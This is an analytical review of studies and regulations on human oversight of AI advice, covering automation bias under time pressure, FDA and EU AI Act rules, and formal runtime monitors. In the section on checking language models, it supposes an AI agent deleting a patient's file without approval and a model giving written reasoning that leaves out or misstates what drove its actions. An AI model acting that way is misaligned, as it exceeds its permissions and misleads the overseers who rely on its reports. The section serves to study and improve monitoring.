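Mussi and colleagues wrote their paper with grid, railway and air traffic organisations. It sets out requirements and doesn't report an experiment, but it describes how grid engineers work now. They look for a remedy by hand and test it in a simulation before using it. They could test an AI's advice the same way, without relying on its explanation, if the simulation finished in time. Railway controllers may have only minutes to respond to an accident or technical failure.

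Some of the work could go to people with more time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone can stop or change a single output, from systemic oversight, where developers look for patterns over days or weeks. If the same harmless violation keeps triggering alarms, an engineer could correct the rule so that the nurse no longer has to dismiss them. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poor oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A nurse with 51 proofs an hour could be in that position.

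### Logic puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how people use an AI's help when they have to hurry. They recruited members of the US public online and gave them puzzles in which they had to choose a medicine for an imaginary alien, using its symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its explanation was an intermediate conclusion linking the symptoms to the medicine.

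In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw one timer for the whole session and a second that recommended finishing each puzzle within 60 seconds. The second timer turned red when the minute was up, but participants could continue. Some groups saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. Participants scored 1 for choosing the best medicine and 0.5 for an acceptable one. The last column shows how often people gave the AI's answer when a better one existed.

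| Assistance | Timers | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed inferior or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | no | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | no | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When participants saw the advice first, time pressure nearly halved the time they spent per puzzle and hardly changed their average score. But they followed inferior or wrong advice significantly more often. Monitoring only speed and average accuracy would therefore miss that participants had become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

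The check itself was probably part of the problem. When the AI recommended an acceptable but inferior medicine, participants could easily confirm that its reasoning was valid, but they had to go through the other rules to discover that a better medicine existed.

People who answered before seeing the advice followed its mistakes less often under time pressure, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. If the same times applied to the nurse's 51 alarms an hour, the average wait would rise from about 28 seconds to 96. The nurse could look at the chart before opening the proof, but avoiding a queue would require fewer alarms. Answering first may also have disadvantages when there is little time to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2023), who found that people with less time to revise their own answers usually relied less on the AI.

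A fourth set of participants got a random mixture of no advice, advice first and advice second. Without time pressure, they followed mistaken advice shown first more often than people who always saw advice first. If advice seems more credible when it is scarce, people might also trust an occasional alarm more than they should. But the effect didn't appear under time pressure, and people might soon stop giving extra trust to an alarm that is usually false.

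In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes. Time pressure didn't significantly increase reliance on bad advice, but people who had worked with the timers kept hurrying after the timers disappeared. A busy period on a ward could similarly affect how carefully a nurse reads alarms in the quieter period that follows, although the experiment didn't test this.

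Some people were consistently more likely than others to follow bad advice. Their behaviour in the first half of a session predicted their behaviour in the second, while personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly. A hospital might therefore learn more about a nurse's tendency to follow bad advice from responses to practice alarms than from a questionnaire. In an exploratory analysis of difficult puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who relied more on advice scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first.

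Every recommendation in Swaroop and colleagues' study came with an explanation, so the results don't show whether a recommendation alone would have had the same effect. The participants also had no expertise to draw on, because the medicines and rules were fictional.

### Evidence that disappears

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, did include a group without explanations. They recruited 208 members of the public online to check claims such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. Each person saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two pieces of evidence they could click to open. One group got reasons for the verdict, another got reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a control group got a restatement of the verdict and certainty instead. After five minutes, the evidence and explanations disappeared,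 and the participant had to choose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research.

The researchers added the time limit after a small trial run in which participants read the evidence at length and paid little attention to the AI. Everyone in the main experiment had the same limit, so the results don't show what effect time pressure had. The limit may not have created much pressure, because participants took about 30 minutes on average to finish the eight claims and the questionnaires.

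| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. If using a right verdict counts as a hit and using a wrong one as a false alarm, the signal detection measure d′ works out at about 1.0 in all three groups. The explanations may have slightly moved people's thresholds for using a verdict, but they didn't help people separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

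The explanations did make people less likely to open all the evidence. In the control group, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Participants who trusted the AI more also used the evidence less. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation often gave people enough information to decide after reading one document or none. That could help a nurse with 70 seconds, as long as the explanation leads to the right chart entries. If it leaves out an important entry, the nurse is less likely to come across it by accident.

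A d′ of 1.0 is far below the 3.4 that the nurse at the central desk would need. At that level, a nurse who acted on 90% of real alarms would also act on about 61% of false ones, or 30 an hour. Trained nurses judging blood pressure should do better than members of the public judging unfamiliar claims, but they would have to do much better to reach 3.4.

### Faulty advice in simulated air traffic

An experiment at Delft University of Technology more closely resembles the problem of a monitor with bad data. Sixteen students and staff supervised simulated air traffic using an ecological display, which shows the limits of safe action. For each aircraft, the display marked the combinations of speed and heading that would bring it too close to another. The participants all knew the display from earlier work or courses, but none had been an air traffic controller.

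The software gave advice on avoiding conflicts and sending aircraft to their exits. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, after which the software would carry it out. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true position. The display used the broadcast position to draw the danger zones, while the radar screen showed the true position. Three of the four pieces of advice in such a run were therefore wrong, and the evidence was a mismatch between the danger zones and the aircraft's position on the radar screen.

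The researchers linked the two parts for half of the participants. Clicking on a danger zone highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its zone. In complex traffic, these participants were significantly better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with its position. The evidence is fairly weak, with eight people in each group and a p-value of 0.046, but the experiment directly tested whether a display helps people diagnose bad data.

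The better diagnosis did not lead to significantly better decisions. People in both groups often accepted wrong advice, and two of the sixteen never rejected any. This was partly because participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after advice had arrived for it, so many accepted the advice to get control and then changed the aircraft's course. Others noticed an error but mistook it for mere inefficiency, so they accepted the advice with a small correction and had to intervene again later.

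The links between zones and aircraft didn't save time either. In simpler traffic with a faulty aircraft, participants inspected more aircraft and took longer to respond if they had the links. Nobody let the 30 seconds run out. Participants rated their workload higher when there was a fault, but the links made no significant difference to the ratings. Three people discovered the most efficient method, clicking on the danger zones near the advised course, and two of them rejected most of the wrong advice. The researchers had deliberately not taught this method, so the display might be more useful with training.

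Noticing a problem and diagnosing it may also need different displays. In an experiment by Burns (2000) on power-plant displays, people detected sensor faults fastest when related information was loosely grouped, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it was most closely integrated. A hospital could use a simple signal to get the nurse's attention and a more detailed display to explain the signal.

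### Alarm floods in a simulated plant

In a chemical plant, one fault can set off many alarms at once. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, asked 92 people to run a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed the results of 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. They worked in four groups. The first had an ordinary alarm list, the second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI support as well. The AI detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the steps for recovery.

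Each participant dealt with three faults. For the two simpler ones, which affected pressure in a methanol tank, participants with AI support reacted sooner and restored the pressure faster than those who had only the on-screen procedures. They also faced fewer alarms, probably because they stopped the problem from spreading. The differences in reaction and recovery time are unlikely to be due to chance.

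The third fault set off a flood of alarms. For 18 minutes, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating, until a colleague outside could repair the cooling system. AI support made no significant difference to their error rate or to the outcome for the plant. The only clear change was that they acknowledged more alarms. They may not have had time to use the advice, or the advice may have suited this fault less well. The simulator's records aren't enough to tell which.

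Prioritising the alarms did seem to help during the flood. The group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than the group with the ordinary list (p = 0.034) and kept the temperature under control for longer. But Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between the groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. If the result holds, a hospital might gain more by reducing and sorting the nurse's alarms than by explaining each one.

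None of the four set-ups was designed to give wrong advice. The experiment measured how well trainees used good instructions, and it doesn't show whether they would have noticed bad ones.

### Working air traffic controllers

MAHALO was a European project on AI that detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft. It tested its system in real-time simulations with Italian and Swedish controllers, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* reports that there were 35 controllers, all in operational jobs.

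The researchers first recorded how each controller solved conflicts and trained the software on those solutions. They then varied whether the advice followed the controller's own style, the group's average style or a calculated optimum, and whether it appeared as a plain arrow or something more transparent, such as a diagram. Controllers may accept advice simply because it resembles what they would have done. Without varying the style, researchers could mistake that agreement for the effect of a good explanation.

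CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists acceptance, agreement, workload and general feedback among the measures. These matter to an organisation that wants controllers to use its software. But higher acceptance doesn't show that controllers have become better at rejecting wrong advice.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) addresses the lack of time differently, proposing a display that gives the software's reasons only when the controller asks for them. The display shows the path the software has planned for each aircraft, which instructions are ready and where conflicts may arise. A controller can check that a path keeps aircraft safely separated without knowing why the software planned it, just as a nurse can judge a dose without knowing how an automated system calculated it. The developers have built prototypes but haven't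 yet tested them with controllers.

### The missing trial of formal explanations

No published trial seems to have had experts check formal explanations, such as WhyMon's proofs, while a system was running. The closest experiments each met only some of these conditions. The puzzle experiment had checkable reasoning, bad advice and a time limit, but its participants were members of the public. The Delft experiment had an exact display and faulty data, but no professional controllers or proofs. MAHALO had professionals and more transparent displays, but these showed the reasons for advice rather than proofs that a rule had been broken. In the simulation by Nagendran and colleagues, 19 intensive-care doctors received both safe and dangerous advice, but the explanations were the same for both.

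The puzzle times give a rough idea of how long a proof might take to read. People took 41 seconds to solve a puzzle with one line of reasoning shown beside it. An experienced nurse might understand the six-step blood-pressure proof at a glance, but no nurse could read a hundred-step proof from a shared trace in 70 seconds. A trial would have to measure the reading time for proofs between those lengths.

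### Rare failures, long shifts and real patients

Like the experiments on diagnosis, these contained a lot of bad advice, because otherwise there would have been too little to measure:

| Experiment | Time on the task | Advice that was wrong or inferior |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles (Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment) | 20 minutes | 40% |
| Fact-checking (Warren and colleagues) | About 30 minutes, including questionnaires | 50% |
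| Air traffic at Delft | 13 minutes in four measured runs | 38% |

These rates are unlike those in either situation on the ward. A nurse who watches the controllers without a monitor sees one harmful decision in 1,000 and may stop looking for errors. A nurse who only answers the monitor's alarms, 98% of which are false, may stop believing them.

In a study of road traffic management, *Ecological interface design the proximity compatibility principle* (2019), participants changed their decisions according to the automation's reliability even when nobody told them how reliable it was, but the time they spent gathering information didn't change. If nurses adapt in the same way, results from these experiments may not carry over to the ward.

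Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares automation to a felled tree. The more an automated system does for its operator, the more it helps while it works and the more harm it does on the rare occasions when it fails. A simulator session with frequent faults gives participants little chance to become complacent.

Testing at a realistic error rate would take a very long time. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new display raises the share of real alarms that nurses act on from 80% to 90%. By a standard calculation, they need about 200 real alarms with each display for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At just under one real alarm an hour, each display would need more than 200 hours of simulation, or about 500 sessions of 25 minutes.

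Sessions of about 25 minutes are fairly common. In *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023), each controller completed three 25-minute trials with different levels of traffic and unexpected events. Every three minutes, a window appeared with a question about workload or awareness of the situation. The questions provided useful measurements, but they also gave the controllers something to respond to. A nurse near the end of a quiet night shift has no such prompts and may have been awake for much longer.

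The experiments also had less serious consequences than real work. In the puzzle experiment, the best performer in each group won three dollars, and giving a fictional alien the wrong medicine harmed nobody. Professionals in a simulator probably take the task more seriously, but they still know that they can't injure anyone. With a real patient at risk, a nurse might read a proof more carefully, or might stop the drug at once and read the proof afterwards. Stopping the drug first would be sensible if it is safe, but if the patient depends on the drug, stopping it could do more harm than the decision that set off the alarm.

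A hospital could avoid some of these limits by adding test alarms to ordinary shifts, with safeguards to keep anyone from changing a real patient's treatment. It could then see how tired, busy nurses respond to test alarms mixed in with their usual ones. But each test would take attention away from patients, and frequent tests would change what nurses expect an alarm to mean.

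## Official rules and records of monitors in use

Regulators have to decide how companies may sell monitoring and advisory software before hospitals have run such tests, so they must assume something about whether a nurse or doctor can check an explanation. American regulators assume in their guidance that clinicians can do so if they have enough time and information. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make oversight possible but doesn't specify how much time and explanation people need.

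### Time to review a recommendation

In the United States, software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law exempted some of this software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. FDA issued the current version on 29 January to replace one from 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, but companies have a strong reason to follow it, because exempt software doesn't have to meet the requirements for medical devices.

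The law sets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss with each other, such as a laboratory result. It must support a clinician's judgment without replacing it. The company must intend the software to let the clinician "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't rely mainly on the software.

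FDA recommends meeting the last condition by telling clinicians which inputs the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data is missing or corrupted. One of its examples is a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The program shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a clinical guideline, much as a proof tree links a rule to entries in a record. The program also reports whether any expected information was missing. A proof tree doesn't do this, so the developer of a monitor like WhyMon would have to add a separate check for missing data.

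FDA doesn't accept that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" meets the last condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the software's advice. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. This includes relying on wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would oversee the same program as a device if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

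The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the 2022 guidance placed the limit on urgent use under the condition about supporting a clinician's judgment. The revised guidance moves the limit to the condition about independent review, which leaves FDA's overall approach the same but ties the limit directly to whether anyone has time to check an explanation. Covington adds that FDA still hasn't made clear when a decision counts as time-critical.

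The blood-pressure monitor would probably fail to qualify, both because it analyses repeated measurements and because the nurse has to respond before the dose takes effect. Even a perfectly clear proof wouldn't change either fact. The manufacturer could still sell the monitor, but as a medical device under FDA oversight.

For slower decisions, FDA's approach depends on clinicians being able to use the information they receive. The experiments on diagnosis give some reason to doubt that they can, because clinicians often followed wrong advice even when they could see an explanation. FDA says developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but it doesn't set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that clinicians must catch.

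FDA's preference for prioritised lists could make overreliance worse. The agency accepts a prioritised list of options as support for a clinician's judgment, but treats a single specific answer as a directive unless only one option is clinically appropriate. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, however, a ranked list misled radiologists more than a short answer did in the few cases that GPT-4 got wrong. Regulators therefore have reason to test a format before they treat it as a safeguard.

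### What European law requires

The AI Act places duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems and on the organisations that use them, called deployers. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe any technical ability to explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider may therefore be able to comply without explaining each decision, if deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

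*Article 14*, also in the European Commission's text, requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. These people must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. A company can make them aware with a warning or a training course, but they may still accept wrong advice. The article doesn't set a minimum time for review, and these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

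The stop function has to halt the system "in a safe state". Cutting off the supply may not be safe for a patient who depends on the drug, so the designer might have the button hold the dose at its last safe level and call a doctor. An explanation of the alarm would help the doctor decide what to do next, but the patient's immediate safety wouldn't depend on anyone reading it.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a person's face from a distance. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. A second person can catch the first one's mistakes, but two people who trust the same system may make the same mistake. A similar rule for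 the central desk would double its reviews to about 102 an hour.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, as part of an effort to simplify its AI rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the transparency duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in products that already have EU safety laws. The blood-pressure controller would probably belong to the second group, as part of a medical device. Regulators therefore have not yet had to decide whether a heat map, a short message or a proof satisfies the duties.

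The amending law also changes EU legislation on civil aviation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online explainer, says that this part of the law helps decide how regulators treat AI inside an aircraft. EASA treats explanations during operations as a matter of human factors, which implies that they must be both correct and usable by pilots and controllers while they work.

### When the overseer cannot act

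The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has less confidence in explanations. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which doesn't offer a legal interpretation, lists assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers wrong or misleading, including the assumption that explainable AI improves it. The EDPS argues that explanations usually clarify routine decisions but may not reveal that a system has met a situation it can't handle, which is when people most need to intervene. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model look legitimate.

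The only experiment EDPS describes in support of this is the one on antidepressants, which doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the wrong advice. EDPS still recommends that automated systems give a clear rationale for their decisions, along with a confidence score.

Its real cases are more convincing evidence of a different problem, that people may understand a mistake and still be unable to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, staff had targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Better explanations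 might have helped staff in both cases identify more mistakes, but wouldn't have given them the time or permission to correct them.

The EDPS also describes a study of 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer who wants to avoid conflict with a manager may make little use of evidence that the system is wrong.

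Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work the EDPS uses, identify four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the authority to override it, and intentions that suit the role. An explanation can help only with the information. If nurses still let harmful doses through after a hospital introduces proofs, the proofs may be unclear, but the nurses may also lack time or fear criticism for stopping a drug the patient turns out to need.

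The EDPS recommends giving overseers enough time for the particular decision. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Similarly, the nurse needs much less time to confirm that the record contains no recent low reading than to decide whether the patient needs the drug. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says deployers should treat the system as if it acted on its own. A hospital that followed this advice would add safeguards instead of counting the nurse's approval as proof of an independent check.

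A formal monitor can take over part of the overseer's job. EDPS quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argues that an operator can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions are acceptable. The blood-pressure monitor does this real-time check and leaves the nurse to judge whether the decisions are acceptable.

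### Monitoring an aircraft with RTLola

Engineers have used RTLola, the monitoring language that Schwenger describes, for unmanned aircraft. An RTLola monitor receives streams of measurements and computes new streams from them. In one of Schwenger's examples, the monitor receives an aircraft's position and the waypoints the aircraft has to reach. When the aircraft reaches a waypoint, the monitor compares the distance flown since the previous waypoint with the straight-line distance between the two. It sends a warning if the difference is too large, and an error message after more than ten such deviations.

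Other rules check the measurements themselves. One triggers an alarm if two velocity readings disagree several times in a row, and another does so if a barometer sends fewer than 9 or more than 11 readings per second. These rules address some of the faults that a proof assumes won't occur. On the ward, a similar rule could warn the nurse whenever two minutes passed without a pressure reading, so the nurse would be more likely to notice a reading lost at minute 17.

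An aircraft's monitor must not run out of memory during a flight, so RTLola calculates in advance how much memory the monitor will need and rejects any rule that could need an unlimited amount. For example, it rejects the rule that every request must receive an answer within a second, because the monitor would have to store every request from the last second, and there may be any number of them. The engineer has to write an approximation that needs a fixed amount of memory.

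The approximation can miss violations. Suppose the monitor counts barometer readings once a second, and the barometer sends three, seven, seven and three readings in four consecutive half-seconds. The monitor counts ten readings each time, although 14 arrived during the middle two half-seconds. WhyMon could check the exact rule and return a proof, but its memory use would depend on the events that arrived. An engineer with a small onboard computer might reasonably prefer RTLola, even though its alarms come with only a fixed message.

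Schwenger reports that RTLola's interpreter processes an event in 1.5 microseconds, or about 670,000 events per second. The figure comes from RTLola's developers, who use the interpreter to test rules against recorded data. Neither the speed nor the memory guarantee shows how many in-flight alarms were justified or whether any of them prevented an accident.

The aircraft can also respond to the alarm before a person reads it. Schwenger describes an arrangement in which the alarm switches control to a simpler, formally verified controller that shuts the system down safely. The explanation then matters mainly to the investigators who examine the log after the flight. The same arrangement could help a medical device reach a safe state, if its designers can define a state that is safe for every patient.

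### Checking what a language model writes

Amazon's automated reasoning checks compare a language model's answer with rules written in formal logic and return a logical reason for accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a hospital's rules allow visitors until 8 p.m., except in intensive care, where they must leave at 6 p.m. If a chatbot told a family they could stay in intensive care until 8 p.m., the software could reject the answer and cite the exception.

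The software's reason is exact only for the logical version of the answer. If the software failed to recognise "the unit" as intensive care, it could accept the chatbot's answer and give a valid reason based on the general rule. Leonelli's proposal for benefits claims has the same weakness. A user who sees only the logical reason may not notice the error, so the screen should also show how the software interpreted the original sentence.

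Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and another program can read this text and raise an alarm if it finds signs of harmful behaviour. The explanation then comes from the monitored system itself. Unlike with WhyMon's proofs, no checking program can confirm that the written reasoning is faithful to the model's computation. The model may leave out a factor that affected its decision, or give a plausible reason that had no effect. An alarm based on the text can still be useful, because a written plan to do something harmful is a good reason to stop the model. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

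A monitor can avoid some of this uncertainty by also reading the record of what the model did. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking only the final response can miss unnecessary steps, incomplete tasks and correct answers reached through unsafe actions. If a rule forbids deleting a patient's file without approval, a formal monitor can compare the deletion with the record of approvals, whatever reason the model wrote. The written reasoning may then help an engineer form a theory about why the model deleted the file, but the engineer would have to test that theory separately, as with any other post-hoc explanation.

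### Explanations in everyday monitoring

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring machine learning systems in production, where they process live data and affect users or organisations. More than half of the sources were blogs, company documents and other material from outside academic publishing. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated the monitoring in live use. For generative AI, such as language models, most of the evidence came from outside academic publishing and from vendors' own claims.

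The review treats explanations mainly as something to measure. It lists changes in feature attribution among the properties that engineers monitor, alongside accuracy, calibration and changes in a model's predictions. Engineers can use changes in attribution to detect drift, as in the port surveillance study, without showing an attribution to anyone who has to judge a single decision. The fact that a monitoring system uses attributions is therefore not evidence that they help a nurse or a pilot.

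The review also found that software handles much of the detection and reporting of problems, but people still do much of the investigation and response. Better explanations could help most with the investigation. But no source covered an entire production system, from the incoming data to the people who use the output. An explanation of the model alone might lead an engineer to retrain it when the fault was a broken sensor.

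An earlier review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), covered 136 sources, 100 of them academic. It found that technical matters such as accuracy and drift received much more attention than responsible use and had more mature tools. Both reviews mention a separate study of AI monitoring in healthcare that found little evidence or practical guidance. Companies and hospitals may have useful unpublished results, and a search for machine learning monitors could miss formal monitors attached to ordinary software. Still, the published research gives a hospital little help in choosing an explanation for its staff.

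### Measuring prevented harm

Regulations show what a company must provide, and deployment records can show how often a monitor raised an alarm and what people did next. Neither shows whether an explanation prevented harm. Suppose a log shows that a nurse opened a proof and stopped an increase ten seconds later. The nurse might have stopped it just as quickly after an alarm without a proof, and the patient might have come to no harm if the increase had continued.

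A hospital could get better evidence by randomly assigning shifts to receive either proofs or bare alarms. It would have to record whether the nurse opened the proof, how long they took to respond, what they did and what happened to the patient. Article 13 requires providers to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret a system's logs. These logs could supply part of the record if the designers included the nurse's actions as well as the controller's.

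Live use would produce real alarms faster than short simulator sessions. At the invented central desk, the hospital would take about nine days to collect the 200 real alarms needed for each display. Clinicians would have to review about 10,700 alarms per display to find them, and nearly all would be false. If the controllers made one harmful decision a day instead of one an hour, collecting 200 real alarms per display would take about seven months. Detecting a difference in injuries would probably take longer, because some patients would recover from a wrong dose and others would deteriorate for unrelated reasons.
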